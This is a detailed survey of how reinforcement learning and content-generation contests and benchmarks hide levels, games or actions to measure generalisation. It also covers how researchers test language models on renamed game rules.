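General Video Game AI gave its learning agents two levels per game to practise on. Between 2018 and 2020, four larger reinforcement learning contests offered far more practice material but still ranked entries on levels or games that entrants had not seen. Entrants trained their own agents in the first two contests, while the organisers of the other two trained agents using code that entrants submitted.

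| Contest | Hidden from entrants | Who trained the ranked agents | Winner | Best baseline | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retro Contest, 2018 | 11 new Sonic levels | Entrants, plus a fixed amount of learning on each hidden level | 4,692 | 4,070 | 10,000 |
| Obstacle Tower, 2019 | Five generated towers | Entrants | 19.4 floors | About 3 floors | 100 floors |
| MineRL, 2020 | An altered Minecraft, and the meaning of actions | Organisers | 72.5 | 2.9 | 1,571 |
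| Procgen, 2020 | Four games | Organisers | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1 |

The baselines are standard learning programs that the organisers supplied for comparison. The Procgen score is an average over 20 games, scaled so that 0 is roughly what an agent gets without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible.

### Sonic levels made for the final

The first of the four used Sonic the Hedgehog, a series of platform games. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), entrants could train on any data. Each agent then got 1 million steps on each hidden level, about 18 hours of game time, and could keep learning as it played. Its score was the average over all its attempts, so it had to learn quickly. An agent earned 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed.

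In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) had tried this scoring on 11 levels from the original games. PPO scored 1,489 when it started from scratch on each level and 3,128 after training on the training levels. Four people averaged 7,438. A script that replayed its most successful button presses, without using the screen input, scored 1,904, more than PPO from scratch. It did so even though the game randomly delayed a quarter of all actions by one frame, which was intended to disrupt memorised sequences.

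During the two-month contest, entrants could see their agents' scores on five other levels, along with videos of the agents playing. OpenAI ran 4,448 evaluations for 229 teams, or about 20 per team, and expected some teams to overfit to those five levels. For the final, it therefore ran the latest submission from each of the top ten entrants three times on 11 new levels made by skilled designers. The order changed little, and the team Dharmaraja stayed first. This stability supports the ranking but doesn't rule out overfitting, since all ten agents could have scored lower on the new levels.

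OpenAI concluded that the winners had used general machine learning and not tricks specific to the contest. That is mostly fair. Dharmaraja's entry was OpenAI's pre-trained PPO with colour images, more button combinations and a bonus for reaching new screens, changes that could help in many games. However, the third-placed entrant added training levels from Sonic games for other consoles, which helps only with Sonic games. Dharmaraja beat the pre-trained PPO baseline by 622 points, so anyone who ran OpenAI's code could have got most of the winning score.

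### A hundred towers to practise on

Obstacle Tower (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) is a three-dimensional game in which the player climbs as many as 100 increasingly difficult floors. To generate a floor, the game first creates a sequence of tasks, such as fetching a key, solving a puzzle and unlocking a door. It then lays the tasks out as rooms on a grid, fills each room from a template, and picks the lighting and a visual theme.

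Entrants in the Obstacle Tower Challenge trained their agents on 100 towers, each with its own seed, and the organisers tested the finished agents on five others. The Mario organisers had published their level generator, but the game company Unity kept Obstacle Tower's source code closed until the contest was over. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* explains that this was to stop anyone reverse-engineering the task or the evaluation.

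Many entries in the Obstacle Tower Challenge got stuck at floor 5, where locked doors first appear. The standings in Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge Round 2 begins today* show more than 20 entrants averaging between 5.0 and 5.4 floors. The second round added new puzzles and graphics, which Google Cloud, a sponsor, thought might stop many of the first-round agents.

The order changed considerably between rounds. Joe Booth, who describes his entry in Towards Data Science's *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition*, fell from second to fourth, and a Finnish team rose from 20th or lower to sixth. These changes are poor evidence of adaptive overfitting, because entrants kept improving their agents between rounds and the game had also changed. Luck may also have decided some places. The published averages are all multiples of 0.2 floors, which is consistent with each agent playing each of the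 five towers only once, and less than one floor separated fourth place from sixth.

Alex Nichol, first author of the Sonic paper, won with an average of 19.4 floors. Unity's human testers had reached about 15 after five minutes of practice, though on an earlier version of the game. Nichol trained one network to recognise objects such as boxes and doors and another to imitate recordings of human play, then improved the second with a variant of PPO. The Finnish team used one network for floors 0 to 4 and another for floors 5 to 9. Both methods worked on unseen towers, but they involved a lot of preparation specific to this game.

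Juliani and colleagues had a harder test that might have shown how much the agents depended on that preparation. They trained Rainbow, a refined DQN, on 100 towers in two visual themes. It climbed 3.4 floors in new towers with those themes and 0.8 in towers with a new theme. People also did worse with a new theme, climbing 9.3 floors compared with 15.6 in familiar ones. Unity left this test out of the contest because its baseline agents had failed so badly.

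Songbin Choi, who came third, trained on all 100 towers without keeping any back for checking, and suspected that his agent had overfitted.

### How many levels close the gap

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* gives an idea of how many training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones. In its game, CoinRun, the agent must reach a coin at the far right of a generated level without hitting an obstacle. The researchers used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, for the same number of steps each time. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator. They tried two networks, a small one that was then standard for Atari games and a larger one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs.

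| Training levels | Small network: training | Test | Gap | Large network: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
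| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

Trained on 100 levels, both networks solve nearly every training level but only two thirds of the new ones. The large network's generalisation gap falls below one point at 8,000 levels, while the small network's is still 1.7 points at 16,000, so the number of levels needed depends on the learner as well as the game. More training levels probably help because each one makes memorising harder, while a rule such as "jump when a gap is near" is no harder to learn for 10,000 levels than for 100.

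The game matters at least as much. In a maze game, the gap between scores on training levels and held-out levels was 24 points with 1,000 training levels, and it did not fall below one point until there were 64,000.

A small gap between training and test scores also doesn't mean that an agent plays well. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 in training and 11.4 in the test. Agents trained on unlimited levels scored 15.9 in the test, about 40% more. Training scores rose too, from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The researchers think that a large mix of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on easier levels help on harder ones.

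*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extends the experiment to the 16 games of the Procgen Benchmark, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Designing that many levels by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,700 hours per game, so in practice they have to be generated by a program.

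Thousands of levels per game is therefore a sensible starting point for an organiser who wants agents to play new levels as well as old ones, but finding the number for a particular game requires plotting the curve. One Procgen training run takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so with 16 games and four runs of each, every point on the curves takes about 1,500 GPU-hours. For routine tests, the Procgen researchers recommend 500 training levels per game, or 200 in an easier mode. They chose a size at which agents are only beginning to generalise, so these tests compare how much different methods learn from too few levels.

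Each of Obstacle Tower's 100 seeds generates a tower with many floors, so an agent that climbed 20 floors in every tower would have practised on 2,000 generated floors. The large network still had a seven-point gap at 2,000 CoinRun levels, so Choi's suspicion was reasonable, although a floor is not equivalent to a CoinRun level.

Later contests provide weaker evidence that training on more levels helps. The running race in AI-Olympics, an online series held from 2021 to 2023, began with two maps, and the organisers added two more in each later round. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Olympics* that agents did steadily better on newly introduced maps, and attribute this to entrants adding each round's maps to their training data. Entrants had also had longer to improve their programs, which may also explain some of the improvement.

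### Submitting a learning procedure

A finished agent may rely on hand-written rules or on far more computing than its rivals had, and its score does not show this. Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*, propose ranking learning procedures instead of finished agents. They developed the idea for MineRL, a contest in which agents try to obtain a diamond in the building game Minecraft. An agent has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools before it can mine a diamond. Entrants received many recordings of people playing.

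In the first round, entrants trained agents themselves and submitted them as usual. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the final round worked:

1. The entrant submits the code that trains an agent, without the trained agent.
2. The organisers delete every file larger than 4 MB, to keep out networks that the entrant has already trained, and run the code without an internet connection.
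3. They start a new network from random weights and let the code train it in a version of Minecraft with unfamiliar graphics and altered actions. Training stops after 8 million frames of play or six days.
4. They run the resulting agent 100 times, and its average score counts.

The organisers discarded the earlier agent's weights, which stored whatever it had learned about particular levels, graphics or test items. The new agent could learn only from the recordings and its 8 million frames.

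Retraining submissions is slow and expensive. In 2019, 13 teams qualified for the final, and each could submit up to five training procedures. At six days each, that is up to 390 machine-days. Faster hardware could not shorten this, because the test fixed both the training time and the machine. The results came in late. Houghton and colleagues recommend retraining only the best entries from an open first round, as MineRL did.

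In 2019, none of the first round's top three teams was among the top nine in the final, and the team that had been fifth won. Milani and colleagues don't say why the leaders disappeared. Retraining may have exposed overfitting, or the teams may have broken a rule or dropped out.

### Disguised actions

Entrants still used their knowledge of Minecraft despite the new graphics. The top nine teams in 2019 all shortened the list of actions, for example by removing those that human experts rarely used. For 2020, the organisers therefore disguised the actions and the agent's inventory. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) explains the method.

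They trained a pair of neural networks. The encoder g turned an action x into a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and the decoder f turned such a list back into an action. Training minimised the difference between f(g(x)) and x, and penalised the decoder whenever a list produced an invalid action. The agent chose a list z, and the game carried out f(z). Entrants saw only the numbers, so they could not write a rule such as "if you have three planks, make a table".

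This is a stronger form of obfuscation than renaming the words in a GDL game, because entrants had no readable rules to work from.

Most of the leading teams handled the disguise with a method already used in the organisers' baselines. They took the disguised actions from the recordings of human play, sorted them by similarity into about 100 groups, and let the agent choose between the groups' averages. This produces a small set of useful actions without anyone knowing what they are, and would work in any game with recordings. Guss and colleagues say the disguise completely prevented hand-tailored actions.

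Agents still saw an ordinary picture of the scene, and entrants knew the game was Minecraft. *SEIHAI* (2021), a paper on one of the entries, describes splitting the task into five stages that follow Minecraft's chain of items, with a separate agent for each. Several other teams also divided the task into stages, using the rewards to tell which stage an agent had reached. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of Minecraft shaped these designs.

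The final ranking again differed from the provisional one:

| Team | First round | Final, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| cit-ec.de | 6.4 (5th) | 72.5 (1st) |
| HelloWorld | 19.8 (1st) | 39.6 (2nd) |
| michal_opanowicz | 9.3 (3rd) | 13.3 (3rd) |
| NoActionWasted | 16.5 (2nd) | 12.8 (4th) |

The winner, cit-ec.de, had only imitated the recordings in the first round, and for the final it switched to a method that also trained its agent in the game. Its rise therefore doesn't mean that its rivals had overfitted.

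Nobody obtained a diamond, which was worth 1,024 of the 1,571 available points. The winning average is roughly what an agent would score if it got only as far as a stone pickaxe or a furnace. The top nine teams averaged 8.1 in the first round, down from 31.8 in 2019. The disguise probably caused some of this drop, but the organisers had also strictly limited computing in that round.

Guss and colleagues suggest a further safeguard, which is to train each submission in a second, different game as well.

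### Training on games the entrant has never seen

The Procgen competition, held the same year, used a similar design on a larger scale. Entrants had the 16 public Procgen games, and the organisers wrote four more that they kept secret. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that entrants submitted training code from the start. The organisers ran the code separately on each game, for 8 million steps and at most two hours on one GPU, and tested each agent on 1,000 random levels. The hidden games therefore tested whether the training code could learn a new game rather than whether a trained agent could play one it had never seen.

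In the final, the top ten teams competed in two tracks, one with 200 training levels per game and one with no limit. Teams could enter different code in each. These are some of the results:

| Team | 200 levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.61 (1st) | 0.77 (1st) |
| MSRL | 0.53 (2nd) | 0.67 (7th) |
| Joao Schapke | 0.44 (8th) | 0.73 (2nd) |
| three_thirds | 0.37 (10th) | 0.69 (6th) |
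| Baseline (PPO) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

All the methods did worse with 200 levels, as the gap curves suggested, and some lost much more than others. Schapke's method would have finished well ahead of MSRL's in a contest with unlimited levels, but MSRL's did better with only 200.

The final alone could take up to 240 GPU-hours per team, with 20 games, two tracks, three repetitions and two hours per run. The organisers counted only the best of the three repetitions, which raises every score a little and favours methods with inconsistent results.

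The hidden games also affected the scores entrants received before the final. One of them counted for half of the score in the first round, and all four counted for half in the second. Entrants could therefore keep design changes that raised this combined score, so the hidden games had already served as validation games when the organisers reused them in the final. The final added no new games, and the hidden ones made up only a fifth of its score. Mohanty and colleagues don't publish the second-round ranking, so readers can't check how much the order changed in the final.

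Retraining also doesn't change the settings an entrant chose, such as the size of the network and how strongly each mistake changes its weights. Almost all of the finalists tuned these settings. MSRL kept the baseline's PPO algorithm and searched for better settings, including network size and a penalty on large weights. This raised the score from 0.20 to 0.53, about four fifths of the winner's improvement. Although the weights were trained from scratch on every game, the settings reflected what the team had learned from its earlier trials.

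Some choices suited the contest's two-hour training limit more than its games. For instance, entrants found that networks with a memory trained too slowly to be worthwhile, and that showing the agent a few recent frames worked better. The rest of the tuning may have been benchmark overfitting, depending on how well the settings would work on unfamiliar games. The final ranking doesn't show this because it averages scores from public and hidden games together.

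## Contests for content generators, and generated games as test items

The Procgen organisers wrote four secret games and had to reuse them, while General Video Game AI used 30 test games in 2015 alone. A program that could generate good levels, or whole games, would ease the shortage. Several contests have asked entrants to submit such a generator, and the organisers hide the material it has to work with.

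### Levels for games the entrant has not seen

In the level-generation track of General Video Game AI, entrants wrote a program that received an unfamiliar game and had to return a playable level for it. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that this program got much more information than the playing programs. It could read the game's objects, collision rules and ending conditions, and it could use the forward model to test its levels with another program.

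The first contest was held at an AI conference in 2016, and its four entrants each had a month to write a level generator. Attendees played pairs of generated levels and said whether they liked one, both or neither, and the generator with the most votes won. Three of the four generators tested their levels by simulated play. The fourth, Easablade, won with a cellular automaton, which repeatedly changes each cell of a grid according to its neighbours. One contest with four entries is weak evidence, but it suggests that people don't necessarily prefer levels that a program has tested.

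In 2017 only one entry arrived, and the organisers cancelled the contest. They also launched a rule-generation track that year, which reversed the task. The generator received a level and its objects, and had to write the collision rules and ending conditions. The organisers supplied three sample generators and gave entrants a month, but nobody entered.

### Settlements on unseen maps

The Generative Design in Minecraft competition has lasted much longer. It began in 2018, and the IEEE Conference on Games (2026) lists an edition with a deadline of 1 July 2026. Entrants write a program that builds a settlement on a Minecraft map by placing and removing blocks.

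*Generative Design in Minecraft (GDMC)* (Salge, Canaan and colleagues, 2018) sets out the competition's original rules. The organisers ran every program on the same three unseen maps and gave the settlements to a panel of judges without the entrants' names. The judges awarded each program up to ten points in each of four categories: adaptability (how well the settlement suits the terrain), functionality (whether a player can get around, find food and stay safe), narrative (whether the place suggests a story about its inhabitants) and aesthetics. Entrants could read the judges' guiding questions beforehand. One was whether the settlements differed from map to map, which counts against a program that flattens the ground and builds the same village everywhere.

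The hidden maps did expose some narrow designs. In *An Examination of the Hidden Judging Criteria*, Hervé, Salge and Warpefelt (2023) studied the comments that 17 judges wrote about 21 entries from 2018 to 2020. One of the 2020 programs organised its settlements around a monorail. A judge complained that on a map with an isolated island, the program had no room left for the settlement.

Hervé and colleagues count four entries in 2018 and 11 in 2020, and *Automated Isovist Computation for Minecraft* (2022) gives 20 for 2021. The number had fallen to five by 2024, according to GDMC's *2024 Settlement Generation Competition* (2024). That year's winner simulated villagers who gathered materials and used them to put up buildings. It averaged 6.10 points overall, scoring 7.11 for narrative and 5.32 for adaptability. The other entries averaged between 2.64 and 5.00.

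In the early contests, a score of 5 meant that a settlement looked human-made, and a score of 6 to 9 meant that it matched an expert's work, as Hervé and Salge (2021) report in *Comparing PCG metrics with Human Evaluation in Minecraft Settlement Generation*. On that scale, the 2024 winner barely reached expert level. However, the judges knew that programs had built all the settlements, so the winner's score doesn't show that anyone would mistake its settlement for human work. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because the maps and some of the judges change.

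In 2024 the organisers asked entrants to run their own programs on the hidden locations and send back the results. An entrant whose program used randomness could run it several times and return the best settlement, though the organisers had the code and could check.

### Fitting to the judges

Entrants can't see the maps in advance, but they can study the judges' preferences, because the organisers publish scores, comments and settlements, along with most entrants' code. One team's 2024 entry reused elements of its 2022 and 2023 entries. This is at most a very slow form of adaptive overfitting. If the goal is to build settlements that people like, it makes sense to learn what the judges like.

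A feature can impress the judges without making the settlement better. Hervé and colleagues found that striking "signature buildings", such as windmills, left better and longer-lasting impressions. *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (2021) adds that judges seem to have spent unequal amounts of time on their task and may have missed some features. Under the original rules, judges began at the centre of each map, so an entrant could put a spectacular tower there and neglect the outskirts.

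The scoring guide may also have left out part of what the judges valued. The judges often commented on variety, which was not one of the four categories. One judge in 2021 scored every entry by the guide and found that their favourite did not have the highest score.

### Fitting to automatic measures

Automatic measures would be cheaper and would treat all entries alike. Hervé and Salge tried 14 of them on ten programs from the Minecraft contest. They ran most of the programs at the same 20 places on a map and compared the average measurements with the judges' scores. The overall score correlated at 0.84 with the share of useful blocks, such as beds and chests, and at 0.82 with the share of food-related blocks. The narrative score correlated at 0.81 with the number of different block types.

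They checked about 70 correlations, and five were strong enough to have less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. If none of the measures were related to the scores, chance would produce 0.7 such results on average, so some of the five are probably real. But ten programs is a very small sample, and the measures and scores overlap.

Even a real correlation may not survive once entrants optimise for the measure. The programs in the study placed beds and chests as part of settlements meant to please people. A program written to maximise the share of useful blocks could cover the map in chests. Hervé and Salge say their measures don't seem suitable for optimising on their own.

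Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, nevertheless rely on automatic measures alone. Their benchmark has 12 problems, including Mario levels, dungeons and rules for arcade games. A user submits a batch of, say, 100 levels and gets back three percentages:

- quality, the share of levels that meet fixed requirements, such as being possible to finish
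- diversity, the share that differ enough from the others
- control, the share that match a request, such as a given number of enemies

The benchmark has no hidden part. A generator may call the scoring function any number of times, even while it is still working on a level. Khalifa and colleagues tested three simple search methods that did this, each producing 100 candidates per round for 200 rounds. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates, ended with at least one acceptable item in 224 of 360 runs. A method that used only mutation did so in 191 runs, and random sampling in 32. None of the three produced an acceptable Mario level. For arcade rules, however, every candidate in random sampling's final batch was acceptable, so that problem's requirements are a weak test of game design.

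Khalifa and colleagues count the Mario problem as solved when a program makes levels that an A* player can finish, with 15 enemies that don't float in the air and a mix of tiles like the original game's. The levels may still be dull. The task is to fit these measures, just as the task in the Mario learning track was to memorise a level.

Organisers can add a measure when the existing ones miss something. The organisers of LLMs4PCG (2025), a contest for prompts that make language models generate levels, score the levels for stability, similarity and diversity. They introduced the diversity measure only in the contest's second edition. Without it, a prompt that produced the same good level repeatedly could score as well as one that produced many different good ones.

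Search programs can find such gaps even when the entrant doesn't intend them to. *General Video Game Rule Generation*, by Khalifa, Green and colleagues, describes the sample programs for the track that nobody entered. One evolved rules and rejected any game in which objects were off the screen in more than 30% of frames. The easiest way to pass was to add a rule that undid every movement, so some of the evolved games froze until time ran out.

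The researchers then asked people to compare pairs of games made for the same level. For the Aliens level, people who had a preference chose random rules over evolved ones in six of eight comparisons. They chose rules from a simple hand-written procedure over evolved ones in all 14 comparisons. The evolved rules did better on the other two levels, where people preferred them to random rules in 18 of 22 comparisons.

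### Keeping the games that reward skill

Organisers who generate games for a contest need some way to throw out the bad ones. Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, in *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles*, propose using game-playing programs for this. They reason that skill should make a difference in a good game, so strong players should get better results than weak ones. A game's relative algorithm performance profile is the set of results that players of different strength get on it. An organiser could use such profiles as follows:

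1. Choose some players whose general strength is known, such as a tree-search program and one that moves at random.
2. Have each of them play the candidate game many times.
3. Compare their win rates, their scores or both.
4. Keep the game if the strong players do clearly better, and discard or revise it if they don't.

Suppose an organiser has three candidate games, lets one strong and one weak player play each of them 50 times, and keeps a game if the strong player's win rate is at least 30 percentage points higher:

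| Candidate game | Strong player wins | Weak player wins | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect coins and avoid guards | 70% | 20% | 50 points | Keep |
| Guess which of two doors is the exit | 52% | 48% | 4 points | Discard |
| Push crates into place in the right order | 0% | 0% | 0 points | Discard |

The door game is pure luck, and the organiser is right to discard it. The crate game could be an excellent puzzle, but an unwinnable game would give the same results.

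The reliability of the screening depends on the number of plays. If both players have a 50% chance of winning the door game, the stronger player has about a 0.2% chance of finishing at least 30 percentage points ahead after 50 plays each. After six plays each, the chance is 19%, so an organiser who screened 100 such games this way would wrongly keep about 19.

### Designed, mutated and random games

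Nielsen and colleagues tested their idea on three groups of VGDL games. The first consisted of 18 games that people had designed, mostly versions of arcade classics. For the second, they mutated designed games by giving each collision rule a 25% chance of changing. For the third, they generated 400 games at random. They removed games in which no player ever scored or won, and games that ran too slowly, which left 146 mutated and 65 random games. Seven programs played them. These are the win rates of four:

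| Player | Designed games | Mutated games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer | 44.7% | 30.6% | 25.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 24.9% | 15.1% | 27.7% |
| Random moves | 5.6% | 10.8% | 21.1% |
| No moves | 5.6% | 9.6% | 18.5% |

Explorer, which prefers places it has not visited, beat random play by 39 points on designed games, 20 on mutated games and only 5 on random ones. Nielsen and colleagues had predicted this pattern. The program that never moved won almost a fifth of its plays on random games, so a high win rate for an idle player is itself a useful warning sign.

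The evidence is weaker than these differences suggest. Nielsen and colleagues wrote Explorer specifically for the contest's arcade-style games, so its large lead on designed games may partly reflect its fit to them. With Monte Carlo tree search as the strong player instead, the leads over random play are 19 points on designed games, 4 on mutated games and 7 on random games. Designed games still separate the two players best, but mutated games do so slightly less well than random ones. Nielsen and colleagues had also dropped two of the original 20 designed games because the players' results were too similar or only one player could score, which made the designed games look better at separating players than they were. They also assumed that the designed games were better, without asking anyone to rate them.

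### Evolving new games

In their follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues used performance profiles to evolve games. The strong player was now DeepSearch, another tree-search program, and the weak one never moved. The first version of their measure used the relative difference (the difference divided by the larger value) between the two players' scores and between their win rates. It worked well as a coarse filter. Twelve of 13 designed games got the maximum of 1, 30 of 130 mutated games got at least 0.95, and only four of 400 random games got more than 0.5.

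The relative difference in win rates was much less useful for picking out the best games. If the idle player never wins, the difference is 1 whether DeepSearch wins 90% of its plays or only 5%, so a game that barely works can get the same score as a very good one.

Nielsen and colleagues first added penalties for games that a player could win in under 50 steps and for games that the players could never lose. They then evolved 54 games, 45 from designed games and nine from random ones, by repeatedly changing the collision rules and keeping the highest-scoring games. Of these, 46 scored above 0.98 out of 1, but the researchers considered none of them of reasonably high quality, especially compared with the designed arcade games.

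In one version of Boulderdash, gems stayed in place after the player collected them, so the player could stand on one gem for a second and then head for the exit. In another game, the player won by walking into a deadly cog, but lost if a randomly moving bat touched it first.

Some of the evolved games depended partly or wholly on luck, although the measure should have ruled such games out. Nielsen and colleagues blame the small number of plays, six per player. Evolution makes the problem worse because it keeps the highest-scoring of many games, including some that scored well by chance. For the same reason, the top score among 100 equally good contest entries overstates that entry's quality.

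More plays would have helped, but each could take 40 seconds, so six plays of each of 50 games took up to three hours and 20 minutes per generation. Nielsen and colleagues suggest using simple, fast players to filter out obviously bad games first.

The rule generator that Khalifa and colleagues built used three players: OLETS, plain Monte Carlo tree search and random play. It gave each player a result, made up mostly of its win rate, and multiplied two differences:

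(OLETS − tree search) × (tree search − random)

If the results are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the order is reversed, so that random play does best, both differences are negative and the product is still 0.16. If OLETS and tree search both get 0.9 while random play gets 0.1, the product is zero, even though skill clearly matters. An organiser who uses this approach should require both differences to be positive, and should be cautious about rejecting a game just because two good players do equally well.

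*Evolving Chess-like Games Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (Kowalski and Szykula, 2016) applied the idea to board games of the kind that Pell had generated from a grammar.

### Games that current players cannot win

The main objection to performance profiles is that a filter built from existing players keeps the games on which those players already perform differently. In their follow-up, Nielsen and colleagues left out every designed game that no program played well, all of them puzzles, because such games gave them no useful information. That made sense for their study, but in a contest it would remove the games on which a new method could make the most difference. A program that could solve 80% of crate puzzles would get no credit for it, because the organiser would already have removed the crate game.

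The filter would also fit the test to the programs used in it, because the remaining games would favour similar programs. If the strong player uses tree search, the organiser keeps games that suit tree search, and later entries that use it will look more general than they are.

One reply is that the filter is only a first step. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that their method finds a subset of more interesting games, from which human designers can pick the good ones. They also suggest having experienced and inexperienced people play each game and removing those on which the two groups do about equally well. This would save some games the programs would have rejected, because people can solve many puzzles that the programs of 2015 could not. Testing with people costs more, but the developers of ARC-AGI-3, a recent set of games for testing frontier models, also try out new games on people.

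A less laborious compromise is to let programs reject only the games in which skill doesn't affect who wins, and to have people check the games that every program loses. In the example, the organiser would discard the door game at once but ask someone to try the crate puzzle. This works best when the candidate games are already reasonably good. In the first experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, 335 of the 400 random games ran too slowly or never let any player score or win. A person looking for good puzzles among games like these would have to try many broken ones.

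## Game description languages and generated games as tests of language models

A language model that plays chess well may be reasoning about the position or drawing on published games and guides in its training data, and we can't tell which from its score alone. The hidden games in older contests were new to the entrants' programs, but a language model may have trained on text about almost any game people have played and written about. Researchers have therefore returned to GDL and VGDL. A computer can run rules written in these languages, so it can check a model's answers exactly. Because the rules are text, researchers can also give them to a language model, rename everything in them, or write new games.

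### The same rules under other names

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four language models the rules of 35 GDL games from public collections. They did not ask the models to play well. They asked them to do the work of a forward model, in four tasks:

- give the position that follows from a given position and move
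- list every legal move in a given position
- work out the starting position from the rules, apply a given sequence of moves, and report the final position
- do the same with legal moves of the model's own choosing

A GDL interpreter supplied the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right, with five moves in each sequence:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
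|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | 95.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 | 31.3 |
| All legal moves | 83.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 14.1 |
| Five given moves | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Five moves of its own | 65.3 | 46.9 | 34.7 | 9.6 |

The prompts required the models to give only the answer. That probably hurt Llama's performance most, because the other three can reason at length before they answer.

Some of the errors came from following how a game usually works instead of the rules given. The GDL description of a game called Farmers lacks two rules that common sense would suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked directly, but applied the missing rules anyway when it had to produce the next position. In two small versions of checkers, the starting position lists white squares that no rule carries forward, so they should disappear after the first move, but the models often kept them.

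To find out how much the models relied on familiar words, Świechowski and colleagues obfuscated the games in three ways. "Cell", for example, became "term12" in one version, "openvessel" in another and "AoinIj6" in the third. These are the results for five given moves:

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
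| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Numbered terms | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss from obfuscation mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS. Gemini's drop with random strings was not statistically significant, and by a more lenient measure, the average overlap between its answer and the right one, it did slightly better with random strings than with the original names. GPT-OSS lost about four fifths of its correct answers under the gentlest obfuscation, so its ability to follow the rules depended heavily on the words used in them.

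The difference also grew with the number of moves. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 percentage points lower than with the original names after one move, and 18 points lower after ten. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that without familiar words, models find it much harder to keep track over a long sequence. A constant error rate per move would explain the figures just as well. Between one move and five, the model's accuracy fell from 86% to 73% with the original names and from 77% to 58% with numbered terms. Each extra move therefore lost about 4% of the remaining correct answers with the original names and 7% with numbered terms. If those rates continued, the difference after ten moves would be 19 points, close to the 18 observed.

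A drop in performance under obfuscation doesn't prove contamination. Obfuscation may keep the model from recognizing a game it has seen before, but it also removes words that would help any reader, and it may make names harder to tell apart, such as "term12" and "term13". Unrelated words lowered performance the most, probably because they suggest wrong meanings, which can mislead a model whether or not it has seen the game.

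Researchers could separate these causes by renaming new games as well as old ones. Suppose a model's score falls from 80% to 60% when they rename a published game. If it also loses 20 points when they rename a newly written game, the names were helping because of what they mean. If it loses only 5 points on the new game, familiarity probably accounts for most of the 20-point drop on the published one. Świechowski and colleagues could not make this comparison because all their games were public. They did show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could follow the rules of most games without recognisable names, although it might still have recognised some games by their structure.

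Newer models have since overtaken all four, so the scores don't reflect what current models can do. The study also doesn't establish how well a model would choose its moves.

### Arcade games as text

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts General Video Game AI so that language models can play it. The software translates a game's VGDL rules into English and draws the screen as a grid of characters, with a key to the characters. It adds the objects' coordinates, the available actions and some advice on strategy. The model returns one action, the game advances one step, and the process repeats. By default, the model gets no record of earlier steps.

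Unlike the programs in the original planning contest, the language models received both the rules and the objects' names. A model may well recognise Sokoban, a much-studied box-pushing puzzle, from such a description. Li and colleagues do not report testing whether the models already knew the games.

The translation can also introduce errors. In VGDL, the effect of a collision applies to the object named first, so the rule "avatar key > killSprite" kills the player. The published example translates this rule as the player picking up the key. A sample prompt describes gems as enemies to avoid, although its map of dirt, diamonds and an exit looks like Boulderdash, where the player has to collect the gems.

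Besides wins and points, Li and colleagues measured two aspects of how a model plays:

- meaningful step ratio, the share of actions that change the score or the visible state of the game, not counting moves that immediately cancel each other
- step efficiency, which is 1 − (average steps in a win ÷ most steps in any play)

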